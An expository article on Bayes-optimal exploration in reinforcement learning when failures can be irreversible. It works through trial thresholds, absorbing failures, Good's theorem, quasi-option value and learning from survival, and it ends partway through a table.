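# Bayes-optimal exploration when some outcomes are irreversible or catastrophic

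## What an exact Bayesian agent is and why it tries uncertain options

An agent explores when it takes an action partly to learn from the result. An agent here is any decision-maker, such as a robot or a program, that acts repeatedly and receives a numerical reward after each action. If it always takes the action with the best record so far, it may never find a better one, but if it keeps testing alternatives, it gives up reward it could have had. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

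In Bayesian decision theory, an *exact Bayesian agent* holds a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, updates that distribution by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and computes without approximation the policy with the highest expected total reward. That policy is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that it is the best on average over the environments the agent considers possible, though it may do poorly in some of them. Such an agent will often try an option that will probably disappoint, because it can keep choosing the option if it turns out to be good and loses little reward if it turns out to be bad. The loss is small only if the agent can go back to its other options. If the agent is a robot and the trial wrecks it, whatever it learned is useless. When trials can end that way, the usual reason for trying uncertain options is weaker, and sometimes the agent should avoid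 them instead.

### Decision processes and discounting

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. The *value* of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows the policy from a given state.

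Over an endless future, that total could be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1 (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0.99, the same stream has the value 100. A discount factor closer to 1 gives later rewards more weight, which makes the agent more patient.

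An agent that knows all the probabilities and rewards has nothing to explore. It can compute the best policy from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Exploration matters when the agent does not know which MDP it faces.

### Beliefs as part of the state

Before it acts, the Bayesian agent has a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. After each observation, it multiplies each environment's probability by the probability of that observation in that environment, then rescales the results to sum to 1. These new probabilities are the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next step.

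Counting the agent's beliefs as part of the state turns this bookkeeping into a theory of exploration. The idea is older than reinforcement learning. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to dual control, a branch of control theory that Feldbaum founded in the early 1960s, which treats a system's unknown parameters as additional states that the controller cannot see. James Martin treated Markov processes with unknown transition probabilities this way in his book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967). Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, developed computational procedures for what reinforcement learning researchers now call the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

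Its states are pairs (s, b), or *hyperstates*, in which s is the physical state and b is the agent's current belief. Write o for the outcome of an action: the next state s′ together with the reward. The Bellman equation then becomes

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(o | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ],

where the sum runs over outcomes. R and P are the expected reward and the probability of the outcome, both averaged over the environments that b allows, and b′ is the posterior once the agent has seen o. The only new element is b′. The agent plans over what it will believe after each possible outcome, as well as over where it will be.

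*Knowledge is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) illustrates why an agent's state should include its beliefs. In its example, a pirate's treasure is hidden on a Caribbean island. Being on the island is worth more to a person who knows about the treasure, because that person will dig instead of sunbathe.

Duff's small example, which Amin and colleagues reproduce, has two states, two actions and unknown transition probabilities. For each state and action, the agent keeps two counts, one for each possible next state. If the counts are 1 and 1, it gives each next state a probability of 1/2. After it observes one move to the first state, the counts are 2 and 1, and the probability of that state rises to 2/3. Each step can raise a different count, so the number of hyperstates the agent might reach quadruples with each step of planning and exceeds a million after ten steps. The exact Bayesian agent is therefore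 mostly an ideal, and working systems use approximations such as Thompson sampling.

Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, point to bandit problems as an exception. In these problems, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown rewards, and finding the optimal strategy takes comparatively little computation. A very small bandit problem can show most of what matters about trying uncertain options.

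### A safe option and an untested one

Suppose an agent has two options at every step. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5. The untested option gives a reward of 1 every time if it is good and 0 every time if it is bad. The agent's prior probability that it is good is p. A *trial* means taking an option whose consequences the agent is unsure of, and a single trial of the untested option reveals whether it is good or bad. The discount factor is 0.9.

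If the agent never tries the untested option, it earns 0.5 per step for ever, which has the value 5. If it makes the trial and the option is good, it keeps taking it and earns 10. If the option is bad, the agent earns nothing on that step and then returns to the safe option, which has the value 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A trial therefore has the expected value

10p + 4.5(1 − p),

and this exceeds 5 when p is greater than 0.5/5.5 = 1/11, or about 0.091. That figure is the *trial threshold*: the lowest probability that an untested option is good at which trying it is Bayes-optimal. Putting the trial off does not help. The safe option yields no news about the untested one, so the agent's belief stays at p for as long as it waits, and if the trial is worth making at all it is worth making at once.

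An agent that looks only one step ahead tries the uncertain option only if p is at least 0.5. The difference between this threshold and 0.091 comes entirely from the value of future rewards. For any discount factor γ, the threshold in this example is 0.5(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.5γ), which gives the following values.

| Discount factor | Safe option for ever | Trial, option good | Trial, option bad | Trial threshold |
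|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 49.5 | 0.0099 |

At γ = 0.99 the agent will try an option that it gives only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being good. A bad trial still loses half a unit, but the gain from finding a good option has grown from 5 to 50. More generally, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that more exploration is optimal when the horizon is longer, because the agent has more time to use what it finds.

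Trying an uncertain option can be optimal even when it will probably turn out badly. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the expected value of trying is 5.05, slightly more than the 5 from the safe option. But nine times in ten the option is bad and the agent ends up with 4.5, whereas an agent that already knew the truth would have stayed with the safe option and earned 5. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more familiar example of a racing driver who first accelerates and brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, which makes the first run slower. Bayes-optimal behaviour involves many small losses like these, and the agent accepts them in advance because exploring has the higher expected value under its prior.

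### Why the agent explores without a bonus

An exact Bayesian agent explores even though its equation has no added reward for exploring. Many other learning algorithms explore because their designers add such a reward. The Bayesian Exploration Bonus of Kolter and Ng, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe, adds β/(1 + n) to the reward of an action, where n is the number of times the agent has taken it (including notional observations from the prior) and β sets the size of the bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise adds intrinsic rewards that depend on the agent's current belief.

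Set p = 0.2 in the running example. The trial yields 0.2 on average and the safe option yields 0.5, so trying sacrifices 0.3 of immediate reward. If the agent could not see the trial's result, it would do best to return to the safe option from the next step on, which has a value of 5. If it does see the result, then with probability 0.2 it continues with a good option, worth 10, and with probability 0.8 it returns to the safe one, worth 5. The average is 6, so seeing the result is worth 1 from the next step on, or 0.9 after discounting. This is the *value of information*, the gain in expected reward from being able to use an observation to choose later actions. It exceeds the sacrifice of 0.3 by 0.6, which is the difference between the value of trying (5.6) and not trying (5). For any p up to 0.5, the sacrifice is 0.5 − p and the value of information is 4.5p, and the two are equal at the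 threshold of 1/11.

The gain comes from the agent acting differently depending on what it observes, not from expecting good news. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that a Bayesian agent can predict that an observation will move its beliefs but not in which direction, because it would already have moved them if it could. In the example, the belief goes from 0.2 to 1 with probability 0.2 and to 0 with probability 0.8, so its average is still 0.2. The agent takes the better option in each case, and the average of the two maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. An observation that requires no sacrifice of reward and leaves the agent's later choices open can therefore never lower its expected reward, since at worst the agent can ignore it.

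Amin and colleagues stress that a Bayes-optimal agent values a reduction in uncertainty only for the future reward it makes possible, so the agent has no use for information that would not change what it does. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a new kitchen. The decorations on the wall are unfamiliar, but studying them will not help the robot cook. A novelty bonus would send it to look at them unless the designer prevented this. A count-based bonus is also the same size whether an untested action risks a wasted step or a wrecked machine. The Bayes-adaptive calculation accounts for that difference automatically, to the extent that the prior reflects it.

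Ambrogioni observes that an agent that must learn its environment cannot on average do better than one that knows it from the start, which limits how much exploration can be worth. With p = 0.2, the informed agent would average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, compared with 5.6 for the Bayes-optimal agent. The difference of 0.4 is the half unit the agent loses by trying a bad option, multiplied by the 0.8 probability that the option is bad.

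All of these results are relative to the prior. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez et al., 2012) describes the agent as acting optimally "(with respect to its beliefs)".

### Recoverable environments, traps and catastrophe

The threshold in the example is low because the agent can go back to the safe option after a bad trial, which is worth 4.5. It can go back because the environment is *recoverable*, or *ergodic*, meaning that from any state, some policy can reach any other state. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes this as the property that any mistake can eventually be forgiven.

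The opposite is an *absorbing failure*, or *trap*, which is a low-reward state or set of states that the agent can never leave. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a robot helicopter that has crashed and cannot right itself, and a skier who has gone down into a valley with no lift. A *catastrophe* is an outcome whose loss is both permanent and large compared with ordinary rewards. If a robot breaks one of its two identical lamps, the loss is permanent but may hardly affect its reward. A long repair is temporary but can still lose the agent a lot of reward. In the running example, if a bad trial led to four further steps at zero reward before the agent could return to the safe option, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would rise from 0.091 to about 0.29.

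Much of reinforcement-learning theory assumes that environments are recoverable, mostly for technical reasons. Learning algorithms improve their estimates of a state by visiting it, and *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists ergodicity among the key conditions for convergence because it lets the agent visit all states often enough. A trap prevents this because the agent can't leave it to visit other states. Recoverability also makes very simple exploration rules reasonable. For example, the R-MAX algorithm assumes that every poorly known action gives the highest possible reward. The agent tries such actions and either collects that reward or learns that it isn't there, then continues with better information. This reasoning holds as long as the agent can continue afterward.

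Resets often give experimenters the same protection. In the standard set-up that Beck and colleagues describe, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, an *episode*, and then starts again from a fresh initial state. A crash in a simulator or a lost game can therefore ruin at most the rest of the episode, even if it cannot be undone before the reset. Some set-ups also allow a few practice episodes that do not count towards the score. Beck and colleagues point out that this encourages the agent to take more risks.

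Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, though it rarely holds in problems of practical interest because most physical systems would break before the agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. Cohen and colleagues criticize the assumption more harshly, arguing that an algorithm designed for normally distributed noise will often do only slightly worse when the noise is not normal, but one designed as if every mistake were recoverable may fail catastrophically because it ignores that possibility.

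The exact Bayesian agent doesn't need to assume that the environment is free of traps or that someone resets it, because its Bellman equation has the same form either way. If the agent's prior allows for a trap, the equation accounts for it through V(s′, b′), the value of the hyperstate the agent is in after a bad trial.

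## How permanent failure shrinks or reverses the value of a trial

In the running example, the agent can go back to the safe option after a bad trial, which is why it accepts a trial whenever the probability that the untested option is good is above 0.091. Suppose instead that a bad trial leads to an absorbing failure. If the untested option is good, the agent still gets a reward of 1 on every step. If it is bad, the agent gets 0 on that step and every later step, whatever it does. A robot that tries an unfamiliar staircase and falls and breaks is in roughly this position.

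At a discount factor of 0.9, the safe option is still worth 5 and a good option 10, but a bad trial is now worth 0 instead of 4.5. If p is the probability that the option is good, the trial's expected value is 10p, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 0.5. An agent that gives the option a 20% chance of being good would try it if failure were recoverable, since the trial would be worth 5.6, but stays with the safe option when failure is permanent, since the trial is then worth only 2.

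### Why the gain from learning disappears

In the recoverable example, information was valuable because the agent used the result to keep a good option or drop a bad one. With an absorbing failure, the agent can do just as well by deciding in advance to take the untested option on every step. If the option is good, this plan earns 1 per step, and if it is bad, no plan could earn anything after the trial. The plan is worth 10p, the same as the best plan that uses the result, so the value of information is zero.

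According to *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), new knowledge about an action is useful in two situations: when an action that looked inferior turns out to be the best, and when the action that looked best turns out to be worse than another. An agent in an absorbing failure is in neither situation, because all its actions now yield the same reward.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) helps locate the loss by splitting the value of a hyperstate into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing since the start, and the *value of information* is what the agent's observations add. After a bad trial in the recoverable example, the agent is in the same physical state as before, so its value of opportunity is unchanged. After an irreversible bad trial, with p below 0.5, the value of opportunity drops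 from 5 to 0, and observations can't add any value because every action in that state yields 0.

### Why patience stops lowering the threshold

Let G be what the agent gains over the safe option if the untested option is good, and L what it loses if the option is bad. The trial is worth making when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so the trial threshold is

L/(G + L).

In the recoverable example, G grows with the agent's patience while L stays at 0.5. When the failure is permanent, L grows as fast as G. Both are 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, so the threshold stays at 0.5. The threshold is the same even at γ = 0, where the agent ignores all future rewards.

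Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that has hatched on a weed. It can eat there for a sure reward of 21, or lose 5 in effort by crossing to a neighbouring bush, which has a one in ten chance of having better food. A patient enough caterpillar crosses, because it can stay on the bush if it finds better food and otherwise go back to the weed and stay there. If it could not go back, and an empty bush gave no reward, crossing would make sense only if the better food were worth more than ten times as much as the weed, however patient the caterpillar was.

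Many real failures are long but temporary. Suppose that a bad trial puts the agent in a failed state that pays 0, and that after each step there it has a 0.1 chance of getting back to the safe option. Let F be the value of a bad trial. The agent earns 0 now, and one step later it is either back at the safe option, worth 5, or still in the same position, worth F. So

F = 0.9 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × F),

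which gives F = 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37. The loss L is then 2.63 and the threshold is 2.63/7.63, or about 0.345. Here patience helps again. The failure lasts ten steps on average, so it can never cost more than 5 in total, however far ahead the agent looks, while the gain from a good option has no such limit.

| After a bad trial | Loss L at γ = 0.9 | Threshold at γ = 0.9 | Threshold at γ = 0.99 |
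|---|---|---|---|
| Back at the safe option on the next step | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 chance per step of getting back | 2.63 | 0.345 | 0.084 |
| 0 on every step for ever | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −10 on every step for ever | 105 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

Whether a failure is effectively permanent depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, treats 1/(1 − γ) as roughly the agent's planning horizon, which is 100 steps at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If recovery takes 1,000 steps on average, the threshold at this γ is 0.476, close to the 0.5 for a failure that never ends.

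An absorbing failure can also be worse than earning nothing, as when a wrecked chemical plant might go on leaking. If a bad trial gives the agent a reward of −10 on that step and every later one, the trial's value is −100 at γ = 0.9. That is 105 less than the safe option, so the threshold is 105/110, or about 0.955, and an agent that is 90% sure the option is good should not try it. For a permanent penalty of D per step, the threshold is (D + 0.5)/(D + 1) at every discount factor. It approaches 1 as D grows but never reaches it, so for any finite penalty, a sufficiently confident agent still makes the trial.

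### Small gains against a small risk of permanent failure

In all these cases, patience either lowers the threshold or has no effect on it. But patience can also make an option less attractive when each use gains the agent a little and puts its whole future at risk.

Suppose the safe option pays 0.5 and another option pays 0.6, but each use of the second carries a 2% chance that the agent earns nothing from the next step on. The discount factor is 0.99, so the future with the safe option is worth 50. One pull of the risky option gains 0.1 immediately. It also costs the agent

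0.99 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.99

in expected future reward, which is almost ten times the gain. A single pull followed by a return to the safe option is worth 49.11, and never pulling is worth 50. An agent that pulled on every step would do far worse, with a value of about 20, because it would fail after 50 pulls on average.

More generally, let d be the immediate gain from a risky action, r the probability that it causes permanent failure, V the value of continuing without failure and F the value of the failed state. The action is worth taking only if

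d > γ r (V − F).

The right-hand side is the *continuation loss*, the future reward the agent expects to lose to failure. Dividing d by γ(V − F) gives the highest risk the agent should accept. In the example this is 0.1/49.5, or about 0.2%.

A less patient agent would accept the same option. At γ = 0.9 the future is worth 5 and the continuation loss is 0.09, so the pull has a net gain of 0.01. The highest acceptable risk is 2.2% at γ = 0.9, 0.2% at γ = 0.99 and 0.02% at γ = 0.999. It falls about tenfold at each step because an agent that looks ten times further ahead has about ten times as much to lose, while the gain from the pull is still 0.1.

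A patient agent should still accept some risks of permanent failure. The untested option discussed earlier is good with probability 0.2, and the agent can return to the safe option if it is bad. Suppose the trial also carries a one-time risk r of wrecking the agent. At γ = 0.99, an agent that survives the trial has a future worth 100 with probability 0.2 and 50 with probability 0.8, which averages 60. The trial is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.99 × 60 × (1 − r), which exceeds 50 as long as r is below about 16%. This limit is about eighty times the risk the agent should accept for an extra 0.1. At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 11%, so here the more patient agent accepts the larger risk. A longer horizon increases the value of finding a better option as well as the value of surviving.

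An agent that has already explored a lot has less left to discover, but a permanent failure could still take away its whole future. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal agent for very general environments, may at some point judge that further exploration is not worth the risk, depending on its prior and what it has seen.

### Good's theorem

Even so, a Bayesian agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Frank Ramsey had proved this earlier in a note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, that was not published until 1990. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Torsell identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner of Good's argument.

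The proof is short. Suppose the agent must choose an action a with uncertain utility U(a), and can first make an observation with possible results e. Then

Σ P(e) max over a of E[U(a) | e] ≥ max over a of Σ P(e) E[U(a) | e] = max over a of E[U(a)].

The agent picks the best action for each result on the left side, and a single action for all results on the right. The left side is never smaller, because the agent can always ignore the result, and it is larger whenever a possible result would make a different action strictly better. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself.

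*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three conditions for the theorem: the agent's actions must not change the probabilities of the states on which its payoff depends, the agent must later act as it now plans to, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result also does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. An exact Bayesian agent has one prior and keeps to its plans. Its actions change the physical state, but not which environment it was in from the start.

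Wei extends the result to sequences of decisions in which the agent cannot see the whole state. He compares an action's value when the agent plans to update its beliefs on every later observation with its value when the agent plans as if it would never observe anything again. The first value is at least as high as the second for every belief and every action, even when the problem has absorbing states.

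This comparison separates the effect of a trial from the effect of seeing its result. In the recoverable example with p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the trial itself reduced expected value by 0.3, and seeing its result added 0.9. The irreversible trial reduces expected value by 3, and seeing its result adds nothing. In both cases the loss comes from the act that produces the information. Wheeler argues that supposed exceptions to Good's principle all involve a hidden loss from learning. For an irreversible trial, that loss is the chance of losing future rewards.

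Permanent failure can make information more valuable if the agent can get it without a trial. Suppose the agent could learn whether the untested option is good without trying it or giving up any reward. With p = 0.2, it would then average 6. That is only 0.4 more than it can average in the recoverable example by trying the option, but 1 more than it can average in the irreversible example, where its best choice without the information is to stay with the safe option.

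The theorem can also be seen geometrically. For any fixed plan, expected reward is linear in the agent's beliefs. The agent picks the best plan, so its value at each belief is given by the highest of these lines. This value function is convex, so its average over several beliefs is never below its value at the average belief. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses this fact to show that information never has negative value to a single decision-maker. In the irreversible example, the value function is the larger of 5 and 10p. It is flat up to p = 0.5 and then rises, so it is convex despite the absorbing failure.

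### Kirk's claim that information itself becomes harmful

Kirk's preprint *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (January 2026) makes the stronger claim that permanent failure can make the information itself harmful, even when everyone updates correctly by Bayes' rule.

Kirk models a game in which several players receive noisy signals about a hidden state. Some of their actions can cause a permanent collapse, after which everyone earns 0. He has in mind events such as bankruptcies, sovereign defaults and revolts. He assumes that at some level of belief the players switch abruptly from actions that keep the system going to actions that may end it. More precise signals spread the players' beliefs more widely, so the beliefs cross that level more often. Kirk concludes that greater precision raises the probability of collapse over every finite period, and that the players would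 do better to choose noisier signals.

Kirk measures the probability of survival under a fixed strategy, whereas Good's theorem concerns the expected reward of an agent that chooses the best action for its beliefs. Information can therefore both lower the probability of survival and raise expected reward. In the irreversible example with p = 0.4, an agent without further evidence stays with the safe option, earns 5 and never fails. Suppose the agent gets a free test that passes every good option and one in six bad options. The option passes half the time, which raises the agent's belief that it is good to 0.8 and makes the trial worth 8. If the option fails the test, the agent knows it is bad and takes the safe 5. The test raises expected reward from 5 to 6.5 and the probability of permanent failure from 0 to 10%, though an agent that cared only about survival could ignore it.

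The paper's mathematics also has problems. Kirk's main argument requires the probability of survival to be a concave function of belief near the switching point, so that spreading beliefs out lowers the average probability. In the proof, he derives a smaller slope just below the switching point than just above it. This indicates convexity, which supports the opposite conclusion, but Kirk takes it as a sign of concavity. Elsewhere the paper describes a sudden jump in the risk of failure. More precise information can then lower survival if beliefs start just on the safe side of the jump, but raise it if they start just on the other side.

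Kirk's worked example has two players, who each continue or withdraw at every step. If both continue, each earns a fixed reward R in a profitable state and 0 in an unprofitable one. If either withdraws, both earn 0 forever. A player never earns more by withdrawing than by continuing, so if both always continue, neither can gain by changing strategy, however precise the signals are, and the system never collapses. This contradicts Kirk's claim that precise signals will sometimes lead a player to withdraw, and that no equilibrium then keeps the probability of collapse close to zero. Kirk's equation for the signal at which a player is indifferent has no solution, because it sets a product of positive numbers equal to zero. He also calculates that the probability of collapse in the profitable state tends to 1 as the noise vanishes, but his own formula gives 0.

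Information can still do harm when there are several players. Suppose two partners run a business that closes for good if either leaves, and both then get 0. The market is equally likely to be in one of two conditions. In one, the first partner gains 3 by staying and the second loses 1, and in the other the amounts are swapped. The partners cannot pay each other to stay. If neither knows the condition, each expects to gain 1, so both stay. If both know it, the one who would lose leaves, and both get 0. A single owner of the whole business would gain 2 in either condition and would have no reason to avoid learning which one holds.

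The harm in this example comes from the partners' conflicting interests, and the permanent closure only makes it last. Game theorists have long known of such cases. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) mentions games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first player's move leaves the second player worse off. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) constructs a game in which extra information hurts every decision-maker. Good's theorem does not cover these situations, because a player's information can change what the others do, and the player often cannot convince them that it will ignore that information.

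Kirk claims that his result also holds for a single decision-maker. His example is a colonial power that chooses how heavily to tax a colony and how accurately to measure unrest there, and permanently loses the colony if it revolts. The ruler's payoff is the total revenue before a revolt. Good's theorem rules out the reversal for this payoff, because a ruler with accurate reports could always blur them and tax as it would have with vague ones. Kirk holds the taxation policy fixed while he varies the accuracy of the reports, so the ruler never adapts its policy to the better information.

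In a follow-up paper, *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026), Kirk questions whether expected utility is the right measure. He argues that any reward a modeller assigns to the time after a failure has ended the game is arbitrary. The assigned value matters, since changing it from 0 to −10 per step in the running example moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.955. Kirk would instead rank strategies by their probabilities of surviving each successive step, and compare rewards only between strategies that are equal on survival. Under this ranking the threshold would be 1, and the agent would refuse any added risk of failure, however large the gain. The ranking still gives a single agent no reason to avoid free information. However the agent ranks its plans, free information leaves every earlier plan available and adds new ones, so the best plan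 it can choose in advance is at least as good as before.

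## Waiting for news and learning from survival

When failure is permanent, the agent should try the untested option only if the probability p that it is good is above 0.5. This threshold assumes that the agent will learn more about the option only by trying it. Often, though, the agent can put off the decision until it gets more information. Another robot may be about to climb the same staircase, an inspection may be due, or the agent may be able to ask a mentor who knows the stairs.

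### News that arrives without a trial

Suppose the agent will learn on the next step, for free, whether the option is good. If it waits, it takes the safe 0.5 now. One step later it has a future worth 10 if the option is good and 5 if it is bad. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is therefore worth

0.5 + 0.9 × [10p + 5(1 − p)] = 5 + 4.5p.

Trying the option at once is still worth 10p. This is more than 5 + 4.5p only if p is above 5/5.5, or about 0.909, so even an agent that is 90% sure the option is good should wait.

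The threshold is so high because an agent that waits gives up only half a unit of reward if the option is good, but saves 5 units if it is bad. In the recoverable example, these two amounts were swapped, so the threshold was 1/11 instead of 10/11.

A more patient agent is now more cautious. With discount factor γ, the threshold is 1/(2 − γ), which is 0.5 at γ = 0, 0.667 at γ = 0.5 and 0.990 at γ = 0.99. If the news takes k steps to arrive, the threshold is 1/(2 − γ^k). At γ = 0.9, it falls to 0.71 for news five steps away and to 0.53 for news twenty steps away, where the news barely affects the decision. At γ = 0.99, the threshold for news ten steps away is still 0.91.

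### Quasi-option value

Economists came to this problem through decisions about land. Once a developer has flooded a wild valley, nobody can restore it, but people may later learn more about what the valley was worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, argued that the prospect of learning more is a reason to postpone irreversible development. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state that these early results hold when either the benefits are linear in the amount of development or the choice is all or nothing.

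Arrow and Fisher called the value of the expected news *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as how much more not committing now is worth to an agent that expects news before its next decision than to one that expects none. In the running example with p = 0.7, waiting has an expected value of 8.15 for an agent that gets the news. An agent that waits without news can only try the option one step later, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8. The quasi-option value is therefore 8.15 − 6.8 = 1.35.

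An agent that ignores the coming news values waiting at 6.8 and trying now at 7, so it makes the trial too soon. Arrow and Fisher's correction lowers the value of the irreversible action. Subtracting 1.35 from 7 gives 5.65, which is less than 6.8, so the agent waits.

In this example, the quasi-option value is 4.5p when p is at most 0.5, and 4.5(1 − p) when p is higher. It is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero when the agent is certain either way. By Good's theorem, it is never negative.

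Trying now can be better than waiting even when the quasi-option value is positive. At p = 0.95, the quasi-option value is 0.225, but trying now is worth 9.5 and waiting only 9.275. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper in reply to the economist Freeman, who had confused the quasi-option value with the net gain from waiting, which can be negative. They also point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong. Irreversibility lowers an action's benefits, which the agent still weighs against its costs.

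Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that quasi-option value has the same mathematical form as the value of postponing an investment, which Dixit and Pindyck had compared to a call option on a share. Neither value depends on risk aversion, so an agent that maximizes expected total reward has as much reason to wait as a risk-averse one. An exact Bayesian agent does not need to subtract quasi-option value from the value of an irreversible action, because its plans already account for future news and the subtraction would count the value of that news twice.

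### When better news does not make the agent more cautious

If the choice is all or nothing, the prospect of better news can never favour committing. Epstein (1980) gives a short proof in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Better news raises the value of holding back but does not change the value of committing now. In the running example, therefore, no free news can bring the threshold below 0.5.

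The answer is less clear when the agent also chooses how much to commit. In Epstein's model, the agent makes an early choice x, sees a signal, and then makes a later choice that x may restrict. Let J(x, b) be the highest expected utility it can reach if it has chosen x and the signal leaves it with belief b, and let J′(x, b) be the gain from a slightly larger x. Epstein's condition concerns the shape of J′ as a function of b, at the x that is optimal under the better signal:

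- If J′ is convex in b, the better signal leads the agent to choose an x at least as large as it would under the worse one.
- If J′ is concave in b, the better signal leads to an x that is no larger.
- If J′ is neither, the effect can go in either direction, depending on the signals.

This works because a better signal spreads the agent's possible beliefs more widely around the same average. The wider spread raises the average of a convex function, so a small increase in x becomes more valuable.

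One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways now or later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Let x be the amount of farmland the planner keeps now. An extra acre kept now has no later value if the planner will pave it later. Otherwise, its later value is what it adds as a farm. This later value is the larger of zero and a linear function of the planner's beliefs. It is therefore convex in those beliefs, so a planner who expects more informative news keeps more farmland.

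By the same mathematics, the prospect of better information can justify a larger irreversible commitment. Suppose a firm must decide how large a factory to build and can never sell it. Each unit of output costs 2 to make and will sell for either 1 or 3, with equal probability. If the firm has to fix its output before it learns the price, it expects no profit and builds nothing. If it will learn the price first, it can produce only when the price is 3, so each unit of capacity earns an average of 0.5, and the firm will build if capacity costs less than 0.5 per unit.

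Epstein found that better information could either raise or lower a firm's purchase of capital, and likewise the amount a consumer spends now instead of saving. Narain and colleagues think economists have made too much of such exceptions. They measure caution by how close the first choice comes to the one that leaves the most flexibility, and argue that by this measure the firm is not an exception. That seems right for the factory above, since capacity lets the firm profit from a high price. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect does fail when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is low, meaning that people are unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

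### News that only a trial can bring

All of this assumes that the news comes whether or not the agent acts, which Fisher and Hanemann call *independent learning*. Under *dependent learning*, the agent learns only by acting, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but doubt that it is usual in environmental decisions, where the uncertainty is mostly about what development would destroy. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest.

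When learning does require acting, the best choice depends heavily on how much the agent must risk to get the information. Suppose ten identical robots face the same staircase, which is either safe for all of them or destroys any robot that tries it. If none tries it, their futures are worth 50 in total. If one climbs while the other nine wait one time step, the total is 10 + 9 × 9.5 = 95.5 when the staircase is safe and 9 × 5 = 45 when it is not. Sending one robot is worthwhile if p, the probability that the staircase is safe, is above 5/50.5, or about 0.099.

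This is close to the threshold of 0.091 in the recoverable example, even though the robot that falls is lost for good. The other nine learn from the first robot's climb without risking a fall themselves, so sending all ten at once is better only if p is above 0.909. The calculation does not apply to a trial that can destroy the whole group, such as an experiment with the power supply that all ten robots share.

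### When the only feedback is survival

A staircase that holds once may still give way later. Suppose that each trial is fatal with the same unknown probability r, and that the agent's only feedback is that it is still there. If its prior treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its prior chance of surviving n trials is the average of (1 − r)^n over that range, which is

1/(n + 1).

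Once it has survived n trials, its chance of surviving one more is 1/(n + 2) divided by 1/(n + 1). The chance that the next trial is fatal is therefore

1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2).

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a run of identical results.

| Trials survived | Chance that the next trial is fatal | Prior chance of surviving this long |
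|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1/9 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 1/99 |
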